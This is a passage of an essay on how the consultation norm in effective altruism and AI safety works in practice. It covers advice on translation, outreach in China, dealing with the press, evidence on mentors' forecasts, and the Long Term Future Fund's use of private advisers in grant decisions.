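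Similar work already under way is easier to discover, since most active projects want people to find them. Projects that depend on private relationships are an exception. Wise (2022) wrote *EA will likely get more attention soon* on behalf of staff at three effective altruism organisations. She thought it very unlikely that members should contact celebrities or very rich people about effective altruism, because existing projects already did this and a coordinated approach would work better. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, asked people with a connection to a very rich family to get in touch, and offered to spend the many hours needed to build a relationship.

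A founder could not have found this hazard alone, because outsiders can't see which families Longview is already talking to. The harm can also be harder to undo than duplicated work, which two groups can fix by merging, because a donor who has had four requests from strangers in the same movement may not take a fifth call. Longview also had an interest in handling the introductions itself. Its advice may have been right, but a founder who was close to a donor had reason to ask what Longview would do that she couldn't.

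### Information that should not spread

Some objections are hard to state without causing the harm they warn of. Suppose a founder plans a public guide to tricks for getting round the safeguards on AI systems. One of the tricks still works, which only a handful of researchers know. She can't learn this by reading, because they have deliberately published nothing about it, and she can't tell their silence from lack of interest. Deleting the guide after it goes online wouldn't make people forget what they had read.

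In theory, consulting matters most for hazards that the founder can't find herself and whose damage nobody can undo. These cases are also the least documented, because people who decide to keep something quiet don't usually publish an account of how they did so. The adviser may be unable to explain the objection fully, and the founder then has to take more on trust than she would for an ordinary worry, such as one about her budget.

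### The advice against rushing into translation

Todd worried that translation could cause what he called lock-in. Articles and websites stay around for years and first impressions are hard to shift, so a movement that introduces itself badly in a new language harms its later efforts there. His example from English was that many people still believed 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), although it had said many times that this was not usually the best option.

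He had also looked into China for a year. He had lived there for almost a year, attended a retreat on the subject in Hong Kong, and overseen the funding of a full-time researcher. The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism" used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign and rather like a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" differed by one character from the name of a computer game.

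A senior figure in Oxford who spoke no Chinese would have missed all of these problems, which a literate Chinese speaker could have spotted in minutes. But another of Todd's warnings depended on inside knowledge of the movement. *Doing Good Better*, the movement's standard introductory book, concentrated on charity and global health, while people at the centre of the movement had come to care more about careers, policy and catastrophic risks. A translator choosing a book had no easy way to know that.

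Todd suggested starting with personal conversations, building a group of around 100 people, testing written material on them and only then publishing it. He thought French was relatively safe, and that Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest.

The people who replied had already done what he was warning about. An organiser with experience of Germany and Switzerland strongly agreed with him. Publishers there had brought out German versions of *Doing Good Better* and of a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, but hardly any of the more advanced material. The press then treated the movement as being about donating to charity, and many articles quoted Singer's views on infanticide. The organiser thought fairly simple precautions could have prevented several of the early mistakes. This is better evidence than there is for most warnings, because somebody had gone ahead and the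 predicted harm had followed.

A Czech organiser whose group had also gone ahead drew the opposite lesson, reporting that it could be done and that waiting might not be worthwhile. Todd answered that the group had in effect followed his advice, since its core members already knew the English material well. Todd asked whether the press had described the movement accurately and whether the group had put off anyone important. The organiser thought press coverage had been reasonable, with one exception. He said the second question was complicated and that he didn't want to discuss it in public, so another founder could only have got the answer by asking him privately.

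One commenter, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd but saw a risk in the quiet personal outreach he had recommended as the safe option. The Chinese government closely watches recruitment by foreign movements, so such outreach might look more suspicious than a translated book. Missionary friends had told the commenter about ten years earlier that the police monitored their meetings, kept them to fewer than 20 people and sometimes harassed them. The commenter couldn't say whether this was still true or would apply to effective altruists. Todd had spent a year on the question, but a founder who had consulted only him would not have heard about this risk.

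Todd's warning seems to have had some effect, since he later wrote that people still often asked him about it. By then he thought he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and he wished he had put more emphasis on expanding into new languages. He still favoured finding a capable native-speaking team first and then investing heavily in it.

Funders eventually paid for translations. Rose and Waldmann (2022), in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, invited applications from people who could translate material on AI safety and related subjects. In November 2023, after around 40 grants, Open Philanthropy stopped funding part-time translators and looked for people to work on translations full-time. This change was closer to what Todd had recommended, though it doesn't show that the early grants did harm.

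We can't observe the bad first impressions that waiting prevented, but one drawback of having little to read in a language did become visible. In 2022 a reader of Wise's post reported that the top three German search results for "longtermism", the view that we should give great weight to the distant future, were all very negative. Two came from large news magazines, and the reader knew of no favourable text on the subject in German. Critics had supplied the first impressions there, and those had stuck too.

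### China and AI safety

Todd and Brian Tse's longer guide on the same subject, 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* (February 2018), advised against trying to build a broad effective altruism movement in China. The authorities were often wary of independent groups that sought change from below, and if they blacklisted an organisation, the setback would be nearly irreversible. The guide recommended training specialists instead. At least ten people in the movement should have spent three years or more living in China or studying its role in AI, pandemics and foreign relations, and they should make a few strong connections with Chinese experts.

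A Western founder could have read about Chinese rules on foreign non-profits without help, but would have found it harder to judge how a particular official or professor would react to a particular invitation. A wrong guess could affect every other group that hoped to work there, so the case for asking a specialist first is strong. 80,000 Hours still makes that case. Its current profile, *China-related AI safety and governance*, is stricter than the three-step rule, because it tells people to build and consult a good network and to avoid acting unilaterally even when they think it is justified.

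AI safety work in China has since grown a good deal. 80,000 Hours lists research on frontier systems at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Peking University, an association for safe AI development that leading institutions set up in 2024, and a 2025 government framework that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI. Contact between experts also produced the kind of results the guide had hoped for. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes a meeting where scientists from both sides, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on technical and policy recommendations. Tse later worked at Concordia AI. He and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng discussed the field on Carnegie Council's programme *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), whose introduction called it much more advanced than people generally appreciated.

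*AI Safety in China*, a critic's summary, is much bleaker. It put the number of people with AI safety jobs in China at 10 to 20, most of them expatriates from effective altruism, and judged that their efforts to build a field had not worked. It also called effective altruism a toxic brand there because of the idea of altruism itself, which fits what Todd had learned about the Chinese word. Both accounts can be accurate, because the growth that 80,000 Hours describes was largely in Chinese universities, laboratories and government bodies.

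The 2018 advice looks sensible in hindsight, but nobody can show that it prevented anything. Restraint may have averted a crackdown, or the authorities may never have cared about a few small groups. Chinese institutions also had their own reasons to take up AI safety, and might have done so regardless of what Western founders did.

### Journalists and famous people

Advice about the press is easier to check because the articles are public. Shortly after the EA Hotel opened in Blackpool to house people doing altruistic work, a journalist from *The Economist* asked to write about it. In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) recalled wanting to invite him until a friend strongly advised against it. The residents turned the journalist away at the door, and he wrote the article anyway. Its last paragraph reported that none of the residents had been keen to talk, and ended with a neighbouring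 hotelier's strongly worded complaint about the noise.

Arepo believed the refusal had spoiled what could have been a serious look at the residents' work. The friend, Holly Morgan, replied that she had been running retreats at the hotel, the owner was away, and nobody had time for a visitor. She had heard of several interviews that went badly, and she feared publicity for free housing would attract freeloaders. She had also offered to introduce the owner to another *Economist* journalist, who had already written well about the movement. Morgan was not sure she had made the right call, and did not know whether access would have made the article kinder or crueller.

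The most useful thing Morgan had to offer was probably the name of a better reporter at the same magazine. Anyone can work out alone that a reporter may twist a quotation, but that name was private knowledge. The damage seems to have been small. She sent the neighbours apology cards, and the article is a minor embarrassment.

People with more experience than Morgan disagree about the general rule. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community in the past ten years had regretted it. Sebastian Schwiecker, the founder of the German donation organisation Effektiv Spenden, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years, turned none away and had only good experiences. He noted that he mostly discussed giving to present-day causes, which is easier to explain, in countries where few people had heard of the movement. If the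 aide asked only one of them, her choice between avoiding the press and returning every call would depend on whom she asked. Both men would be describing their experience honestly, but neither could say how the same stories would have turned out without the interviews.

John Maxwell, another commenter on Arepo's post, proposed flipping a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request, then comparing the resulting articles. He meant it partly as a joke, but a weaker test wouldn't settle how publicity affects coverage. After FTX collapsed in 2022, Todd suspected that less publicity that summer would have meant fewer hostile articles in the autumn, while others in the discussion blamed the articles on too little publicity in earlier years.

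The movement's guidance also shifted. Wise thought there had been good reasons for caution, but conceded that the movement had missed chances to explain its ideas as a result. A journalist who replied to her made two points that an AI researcher would be unlikely to know. The first was that editors and readers often shape a story more than the reporter does. The second was that, because so much of the movement's material is already public, refusing to talk can't prevent a story, whereas talking could help a hurried reporter find the right material. As with Hilton's advice on policy, the useful expert is someone who has done the job of the person the founder will be talking to.

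Approaching a famous scientist raises the same fear. *Terry Tao is hosting an “AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning” workshop* suggested using the event to interest the mathematician Terence Tao and his colleagues in the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It warned that a half-baked attempt might put a prominent person off the entire field, and asked anyone who knew Tao or worked at his university to comment. Asking them first was sensible and took little effort. But it is hard to tell how often a clumsy email has this effect, because people who lose interest seldom explain why.

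### How well do mentors judge start-ups?

In all these cases, advisers mixed facts with forecasts. Testing such forecasts requires many projects, opinions recorded at the start and a clear result. AI safety has no such data, but research on start-ups does. *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) uses records from a mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that gives free advice to students, staff and alumni with business ideas.

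When a founder joined the mentoring service, a staff member wrote a short standard summary of the idea and sent it to all active mentors, 144 of them on average. They were mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives, and the service did not admit active professional investors. Each mentor decided independently, without meeting the founder, whether to volunteer. On average they volunteered for fewer than 5% of the ideas they saw. Founders never learned how many mentors had volunteered, and the service gave every venture two to four mentors regardless. These rules matter because a favorable forecast can otherwise help make itself true, as when investors who like a company give it the money that keeps it alive.

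Scott and colleagues followed 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012 and found that about 22% reached regular sales. Ideas that attracted more mentors did only moderately better. In an analysis that adjusted for little more than when the ventures joined, an idea one standard deviation below average in mentor interest had roughly a 17% chance of reaching regular sales. An idea one standard deviation above average had a 28% chance, so even ideas that impressed the mentors were much more likely to fail than to succeed. Adjusting for the industry, the founder's background and the amount of mentoring shrank the gap by about a third.

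Nearly all of the predictive power came from hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. In those industries, mentor interest was a good guide, especially for ideas that came out of academic research or had patents pending. For consumer products, websites and business software, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), which covers 537 ventures and 251 experts, found the same split. The 2015 paper suggests that a medical device is likely to reach the market in roughly the form its summary describes, whereas a founder with a website can try several versions and end up with a different business.

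In the research-heavy industries, interest from mentors outside a venture's industry predicted its success, but interest from mentors within it did not. On average, about 110 outsiders and 30 insiders judged each of these ventures, so the outsiders' advantage may have come from pooling more independent opinions rather than from special insight.

The other result gives less support to the consultation norm, which relies on advisers to identify the worst ideas. The difference in success rates appeared among the more popular ideas, while ventures in the lowest fifth for mentor interest did about as well as those in the next two fifths. The mentors could recognise some of the good ideas, but their lack of interest didn't separate the worst from the middling ones.

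Other studies are less encouraging. HEC Paris reports an analysis of Canadian panels in which reviewers often overestimated the chances of early-stage ideas, especially when uncertainty was high. According to Scott and colleagues, two studies by William Kerr and others found that the ratings investors gave companies when financing them were only weakly related to later performance. The MIT data showed no relationship between ratings and performance among ventures that had raised money from professional investors. Investors may still choose well, because if they had already rejected all the hopeless companies, the remaining ones would be hard to tell apart. Studies of Canadian inventions and of a business-plan competition in Ghana did find that higher ratings went with later success, but the founders in those studies saw their ratings, which may have affected how they did.

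### What carries over to AI safety

The mentors had an advantage over the aide's advisers because there were far more of them, they answered separately, and most had watched many companies succeed or fail. They also had an easier question to answer. Nobody asked them whether a start-up would make other people's companies worse off, which is the kind of harm the consultation norm covers, so their record is little evidence of how well experts predict downside risk.

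The split between industries suggests, by analogy, that experts should judge some AI safety projects better than others. A proposal for a specific experiment is like a medical device, because a good summary contains most of what matters. The aide's briefings are more like a website. After two meetings she may drop half her slides and start visiting different offices, and an adviser's judgment of the original plan would then be about a different project.

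Advisers in AI safety also get less chance to learn from their mistakes. A mentor who turns down a start-up can find out if it later sells well, but an adviser who persuades a founder not to start never sees how the project would have gone. An adviser's record therefore consists mostly of projects that went ahead, much as the investor studies contain only companies that got funding. Someone who has talked twenty founders out of their plans may feel experienced without ever having had that advice tested.

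*Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), which Luc Brinkman co-wrote, argues that projects that do go ahead aren't much easier to learn from. It divides a project's impact into adoption (whether anyone uses the work) and effectiveness (whether using it reduces the risk). Adoption is easy to see, but a project can have readers, citations and funding and still achieve nothing or make things worse, because it addresses the wrong problem or offers a solution that doesn't work. The post calls this "hidden failure". Customers usually tell a company when its product is useless, but an AI safety group may fail this way for years while everyone approves of its work.

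The post opens by paraphrasing Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as saying there is a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. In the interview it draws on, Karnofsky said he tended to think the odds of doing good were worse than 51 to 49, and that they would come closer to even as people took more considerations into account. He was talking about the ultimate effect of ambitious work on AI, and accepted that 60 to 40 might be reasonable for work with a smaller scope.

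Because of that difference, the aide should trust some of her advisers' predictions more than others. If someone with Karnofsky's experience can barely tell whether his own work is good for the world, she should give little weight to a colleague's prediction that her briefings will raise or lower long-run risk from AI. A prediction that a certain committee chair dislikes uninvited visitors is much narrower, and she can check it with a phone call. The post also says that experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to have an impact, and that where experts disagree, one should assess the arguments.

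One reader took the pessimism further, arguing that odds so close to even suggest that the long-term effects of any action are practically unpredictable. Another replied that someone can still steer an unpredictable system by repeatedly measuring where it is and correcting course. If that is right, what a founder learns after launch matters more than forecasts made before it, provided that early mistakes are small enough to correct, which a blacklisting in China would not be.

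A commenter also objected to the post's claim that impact is harder to achieve than profit. Far more people are trying to get rich than to reduce the risk from AI, the commenter pointed out, and competition quickly removes those who are bad at it, so the obvious business ideas are mostly taken. This point, which Brinkman's post left out, helps in working out why nobody else was briefing the aide's committees. A gap in a crowded market is a sign that others have tried and failed, but in a field with few founders, perhaps no one has tried yet. An adviser who has been in the field for ten years is in a good position to know which.

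## How does advice become approval?

An adviser with ten years' experience is equally useful to the aide and to anyone deciding whether to fund her briefings. A grantmaker who has never worked in a legislature will want to consult someone who knows the subject, and may have only a handful of people to ask. If the aide has already asked one of them for advice, his opinion can determine whether she gets the grant, even though neither he nor the aide thought of their conversation as a funding decision.

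### From a ten-minute reply to a rejection

The senior researcher says in his ten-minute reply that he is "a bit nervous", meaning about one slide. The aide thanks him, replaces the slide and starts work. The researcher later forgets the slide but keeps a vague sense that something about the project wasn't quite right.

Four months later the aide's savings have run out and she applies for a grant. The grantmaker worries that a clumsy briefing could do harm, so she writes to two people whose judgement she trusts. The researcher answers truthfully that he has seen the project and had some concerns. The other person has never read the plan but once heard the researcher mention it, and she answers that opinions seem to be mixed. Both replies are based on the ten minutes the researcher spent with a draft that the aide no longer uses. Because both people wrote in confidence, the grantmaker cites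 only downside risk in the rejection, so the aide can't explain that she replaced the slide in the first week.

The researcher has become, perhaps without knowing it, an informal approver, someone who has no official power over a project but whose opinion in practice decides whether it is started or funded. This case is hypothetical. There seems to be no public account of every step for a real project, though grantmakers themselves have described the later steps.

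How often this happens depends mainly on how many people grantmakers trust on a given subject. Suppose there are ten, the aide has consulted five of them, and the grantmaker picks two at random. She has a 78% chance of picking at least one of the aide's advisers. With fifty trusted people, the chance would be 19%. In practice the overlap is probably larger, because the aide and the grantmaker both look for the best-known names.

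Having several funders protects the aide only if the funders consult different advisers. In the earlier example, an adviser had a 16% chance of misjudging a good project. If three funders each follow a different adviser, and the advisers make their mistakes independently, all three funders reject a good project 0.4% of the time. That rises to 16%, the same as with a single funder, if they all follow the same adviser.

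### Hilton's complaint

The fullest public record of how advice becomes approval is an exchange that began in August 2022. Samuel Hilton, who in 2019 had urged policy campaigners to be careful, was now complaining as an applicant. Posting as weeatquince (2022), he wrote in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the LTFF invited applications for policy work but seemed almost never to fund any, especially from new projects. Its published reports showed one grant for influencing policy, made to Hilton in 2019 for work already under way, and the fund had told him of at least one more. He knew of five other applicants who had seemed competent to him and whom the fund had rejected. They included three groups that wanted to start something like a think tank and one that planned a mass campaign.

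The feedback troubled him as much as the rejections. By his paraphrase, the fund told some applicants that it saw high downside risks but couldn't say what they were. It told others that it wanted to fund them, but that an anonymous person had vetoed the grant and it couldn't say who or why. Another reason it gave was that the project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund changed its mind. An applicant can do very little with any of these reasons, and doing the work well even strengthens the last one.

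Hilton called his evidence circumstantial and said the fund might have been right about every project. He also praised the managers, who had seen a draft, and pointed out that he could write the post only because the LTFF published reports and gave feedback. He suspected that other funders did the same thing less visibly, so the exchange is better evidence of how grantmakers in this field use advice than of whether the LTFF was unusually bad at using it.

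Hilton guessed that funders tried to control risk by looking for very senior founders whom they knew well, and perhaps by giving several outside advisers a veto, while policy people cared more about choosing cautious projects and planning for what could go wrong. Some policy people thought senior founders were riskier because they brought political baggage. He added that a grant can make a project safer, for instance by paying for someone good at communications. If that's right, turning down a risky founder who will carry on anyway may leave the project riskier than funding it would.

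### What the managers confirmed

Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, replied the same day and agreed with much of the description. She said the fund regularly supported policy research, but she set a much higher bar for projects that deal directly with policymakers and thought this was right. She could recall three grants for such projects in the previous year, two of them to new projects. The bar was also higher for organisations, because they tend to continue even if the fund later decides they aren't worth supporting.

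She also confirmed that the fund had sometimes turned down projects, in policy and elsewhere, because someone had privately shared information or impressions that made a project look riskier or less useful. To protect that person's privacy, the fund hadn't told the applicant who the person was or what they had said. This differs slightly from the veto that applicants reported, because the fund made the final decision. But an applicant who doesn't know what was said, or by whom, has no more chance to respond than if the person had held a formal veto.

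On borderline policy grants, Bergal said she often relied heavily on the advice of others working in policy, weighted by how much she trusted their judgement. She had two reasons. They knew a lot that she didn't, and the harm from a badly run project spills over onto their work, which makes them "genuine stakeholders" in the decision. She listed four kinds of harm:

- the project might push for harmful policies;
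- it might turn an issue into a partisan one;
- it might leave policymakers thinking that people who care about the long-term future are unrealistic or unpleasant to work with;
- it might take up the space, so that later groups feel they have to work through it.

The spillover argument is a good reason to hear from people already in the field, but it also means they have an interest in the outcome. An organisation that already briefs the committee has reason to fear a clumsy newcomer and to prefer no newcomer at all, and its director may find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

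Bergal then noted that people in policy disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so the choice of advisers made a big difference. This may be the most important point in the exchange for applicants, because two equally careful grantmakers could each ask a respected expert about the same proposal and reach opposite decisions.

Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several of the movement's funders, thought they overestimated the risk of accidental harm from policy projects. Replying to Bergal's list point by point, he argued that bad policies rarely pass because many other interests push back. He added that a recent congressional campaign backed by large Democratic donors had not made concern for the long-term future a partisan issue. He also thought that incompetent campaigners would not get far enough to do much damage, and that a capital city has room for one more organisation.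 From what he knew, at least three grantmakers judged risk by general impression and almost never assessed the risk of doing nothing.

Bergal conceded that the first two harms were very unlikely for most grants. She stood by the other two, because officials form an impression of whoever they meet whether or not a policy passes, and she had seen other projects in the movement take up the space. She also said that the rejected projects she remembered hadn't promised much benefit, so by her account they weren't valuable projects stopped by one nervous expert. If a proposal offers little benefit, a modest risk is enough to reject it, and an applicant who hears only about the risk will try to reduce it instead of increasing the benefit.

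Bergal said that many rejected projects wanted to work on AI policy, where she thought there were few good, concrete things to ask policymakers for. In September Hilton replied that none of the applications he knew of had focused on AI, and that in two years of policy work he had never run out of low-risk things to ask for. They may have had different applications in mind. If applicants had been given written reasons when they were rejected, this would have become clear years earlier.

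### One champion or one objector

Oliver Habryka, another manager, described the fund's decisions differently. He said it generally backed a project if at least one manager was excited about it, and that a manager needed strong grounds to veto a project a colleague was championing. So he doubted that managers with different worries could together block everything.

Hilton replied that he meant outside experts. He said a manager who knows little about policy might consult several, turn the project down if any of them objects, and not notice for a long time that each was objecting to something different. He had no idea whether this happened. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even accurate advisers stop many good projects when a single objection is enough.

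Habryka answered that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts. He added that in policy and in work on biological risks, if the expert tended to be negative, "we probably don't fund it". On reflection, he suspected that the fund asked more experts about policy grants than about others, so some of the effect Hilton feared might be real.

This makes a large number of vetoes unlikely, but it also gives each expert more influence. With one expert, the decision is only as reliable as that person, and Bergal had already said that good experts disagree. The champion rule does not help much here either. It lets any of several fund managers take up a project that the others dislike, but once the expert has replied, a champion would have to overrule someone the fund consulted because the managers knew less.

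The rule also depends on several managers reading each application. This was no longer the default by the time Bergal (2023) announced in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that she was stepping down. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on top of other jobs. The fund had received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, about 17 a week, and funded 263 of them. For most applications, one manager did the assessment and the chair checked it. Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a lively forum to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Applicants now needed enthusiasm from the manager the chair had assigned, rather than from any one manager.

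The assignment could matter a good deal. Habryka, who described himself as probably the fund's greatest sceptic about policy work, interviewed Hilton, and Hilton came away thinking that the whole fund was sceptical of it. Habryka objected to Hilton's summary of his questions and said he asked technical researchers similar ones. Bergal said Habryka had been the main assessor for almost none of the policy applications. She had paired them because she expected Hilton to handle a frank argument well.

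Others suggested easier improvements than a new decision procedure. Jordan Schneider proposed hiring managers with policy experience. Linchuan Zhang, who worked for the fund, thought such people were hard to find and doubted that they would be more favourable to policy projects than anyone else. A later commenter on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* complained that all four listed managers had computer science degrees and no policy background. The list was out of date, as the fund had since taken on Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns. Another commenter asked whether the fund could name its advisers if they agreed, and whether people could volunteer as advisers.

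Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had read a draft, also said he broadly disagreed with Hilton and broadly agreed with Bergal. A second funder's agreement could have reassured an applicant, but how reassuring it is depends on how independently the two funders formed their views. Bergal worked for both at some point while she was chair.

### How concentrated is the money?

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking grants, gives rough figures for each funder's spending on AI safety. The shares below come from adding up the expected amounts for 2026.

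| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Share of 2026 | How it finds or judges projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | 56% | Mostly its own staff's research; some open calls |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 20% | Staff research, with recommendations to large donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | 14% | A small team; newly active |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 6% | Own research; most proposals get no reply |
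| SFF | $35m | $30m | 2% | Part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20m | 1% | Part-time evaluators |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 1% | Calls for academic research |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m | under 1% | Individuals who each give out a budget independently |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4m | under 1% | Fast grants for new people and projects |

Coefficient's share falls from about 74% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, but the three largest funders together account for roughly 90% in both years. The table leaves out the LTFF (about $3 million) and a fund of about $10 million for urgent opportunities, neither of which would change the shares much. All the figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because Coefficient also gives to BlueDot. The SFF figure is a little high because *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies only 86% of that year's roughly $34 million as AI.

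Coefficient's total is also uncertain. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, puts Coefficient's grants for work on transformative AI since January 2024 at just over $205 million. That is hard to reconcile with $400 million for 2025 alone, but even the lower figure, spread over two years, would leave Coefficient well ahead of everyone else in 2025.

A founder with a small plan depends less on the biggest funder than its share of the money suggests. In 2025 Coefficient listed 226 grants, averaging about $1.8 million, and Manifund made 234, averaging about $26,000. Coefficient made about two-fifths of the grants among the four funders with a published count. The aide needs perhaps a year's salary, and she could try Manifund, BlueDot, SFF's faster grants of up to $400,000, or the LTFF. The LTFF makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, but it is looking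 for new leadership and warns of delays. Funding may be harder to find later, if the briefings go well and she wants to hire ten people. Few funders can pay for that, and people may still be repeating an opinion that one of those funders heard two years earlier.

Large funders also do much of their judging before anyone applies. The fuller profiles in the *AI safety funder bulletin* describe Coefficient as usually finding grants through its own research, and Macroscopic as rarely responding to proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, goes further by seeking people to start projects the funder wants to see. In this system, a founder can miss out on a grant because nobody mentioned her name, even if no adviser objected.

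### The same people in several roles

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and that they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to the bulletin, about 30 of Coefficient's grant staff work on AI safety. If both estimates are right, Coefficient employs at least half of the field's grantmakers. Hazell had just left Coefficient to work on grantmaking strategy at the Astralis Foundation.

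Several of the people who taught founders to consult have also helped hand out money. Jonas Vollmer, who told an audience in 2018 that a lone optimist should defer to four doubters, co-founded Macroscopic, then under another name, the following year. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who warned against hasty translation, was one of twelve recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), only six of the twelve agreed to be named, so a founder who had confided in one of the other six would have had no way of knowing that this person was a recommender.

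The organisations are linked too. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours' guide to the profession, discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' primary funder and the writer's former employer. So the best-known source of the consultation norm depends mainly on the field's largest funder. Transformer's article on insularity says that Transformer has the same primary funder. The article also reports that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours, and that a senior AI adviser at Coefficient is married to the head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards.

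None of this shows that anyone abused their position, and Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled the tensions in good faith. Overlap can even help applicants. Bergal wrote that her time at the LTFF had led her to push her team at Open Philanthropy to make grants faster. But the opinions that the aide and her funders collect are less independent because of the overlap.

Familiarity also affects who gets a close look. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when hiring for a new team, taking on someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. A grantmaker with four hours a week has the same reason to favour a name that she or a friend recognises. A former LTFF manager, commenting on Bergal's resignation post, had become sceptical of money moving "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision",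 and recommended full-time managers from a wider pool.

Conflict-of-interest rules address part of this. In an early answer to *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, LTFF managers said that the person with a conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, could leave a note beside the application in a shared spreadsheet. The other managers then decided what to do. The managers were discussing a more formal policy but expected to rely mostly on a fuzzy definition because conflicts have so many causes. SFF recommenders also disclose possible conflicts when they begin to review proposals.

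These procedures suit the cases people usually worry about, such as a manager who lives with an applicant, but they work badly for informal approvers. The LTFF managers described a system that covered members of the fund, so an outside expert who answered a quick email would not have appeared in the spreadsheet unless a manager thought to ask about the expert's interests. The procedures also mainly cover closeness to the applicant, but the adviser most likely to mislead a funder about the aide may be someone who has never met her and runs a similar project.

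A funder can be more open, as Astralis Foundation is in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals that it runs with Macroscopic. The call offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, and has sections on what the funder looks for, what it won't fund and who its advisers are. An applicant can at least see whether a rival is among the advisers. The drawback of publishing names is that an adviser who expects the applicant to find out may soften a true and damaging opinion.

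### Should a few people decide?

The main defence of centralised grantmaking rests on the unilateralist's curse. If thirty funders decide separately, a harmful project can get funded if just one of them says yes. A small group whose members talk to each other can prevent this. They can also share information that people would not put in writing, such as a founder's history of mistreating staff, and can plan a field over many years instead of only choosing among the applications they receive. One defender in a forum debate argued that a few grantmakers can still draw on many opinions, because they consult a wide circle of advisers.

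The LTFF exchange casts doubt on that last claim. Advisers widen a funder's knowledge if the funder asks many of them, and different ones each time, but Habryka described one or two. The same defender compared top grantmakers to chess masters, whose reasoning a weaker player could not follow even if they explained every move. But chess masters earn their ratings by winning games in public, while grantmakers, like advisers, seldom learn whether they were right to turn a project down.

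Critics of centralisation reply that concentrating decisions also loses more good projects, and nobody has shown whether losing good projects or allowing harmful ones harms AI safety more. Rejection may not stop the harmful projects, because a determined founder can look for a wealthy donor outside the movement. One critic therefore wanted grantmakers to tell founders openly when they feared harm, instead of rejecting them without explanation, and to offer them a call with a specialist who could talk them out of the plan or help make it safer.

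Participants in the same debate suggested that a central team screen out clearly dangerous proposals and that many independent funders choose among the rest according to their own views. This seems better than leaving the whole decision to either group, because a common check helps prevent harm and a variety of views helps in picking out promising projects. The difficulty is keeping the screening narrow. If the screeners count "takes up the space" or "would be hard to shut down" as dangers, they'll soon be deciding which projects are worthwhile.

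*Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that AI safety money mostly sustains a self-selecting subculture around the technology industry. It notes that nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in grants for 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety. These figures show Coefficient's priorities, but not whether it chose the recipients because they were friends or because few other people were doing the work. The article also treats AI safety as lavishly funded because Anthropic, which builds AI models, was worth around $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares. But money invested in an AI company doesn't fund an outside group that wants to brief legislators.

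The listing may eventually bring in new donors. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked as much as $40 billion a year in future giving to two such listings. But many of these donors would be exposed to the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that the main existing donors, Jaan Tallinn of SFF and Dustin Moskovitz of Coefficient, were already heavily exposed to it. A fall in AI shares could therefore make most of the field's funders cut back at the same time.

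More donors also won't help the aide much if they all rely on the same judges. 80,000 Hours expects a shortage of grantmakers to delay much of the new money, so new donors have good reason to rely on existing grantmakers. They can do so through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka's organisation launched in 2026. Its first backers include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF, and it draws applications from the LTFF and Manifund. One of its first evaluators, who wrote *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, had already taken part in SFF's process four times. Funders can read almost all evaluations before committing any money, so a single sceptical write-up of the aide's briefings could reach every funder on the platform in an afternoon.

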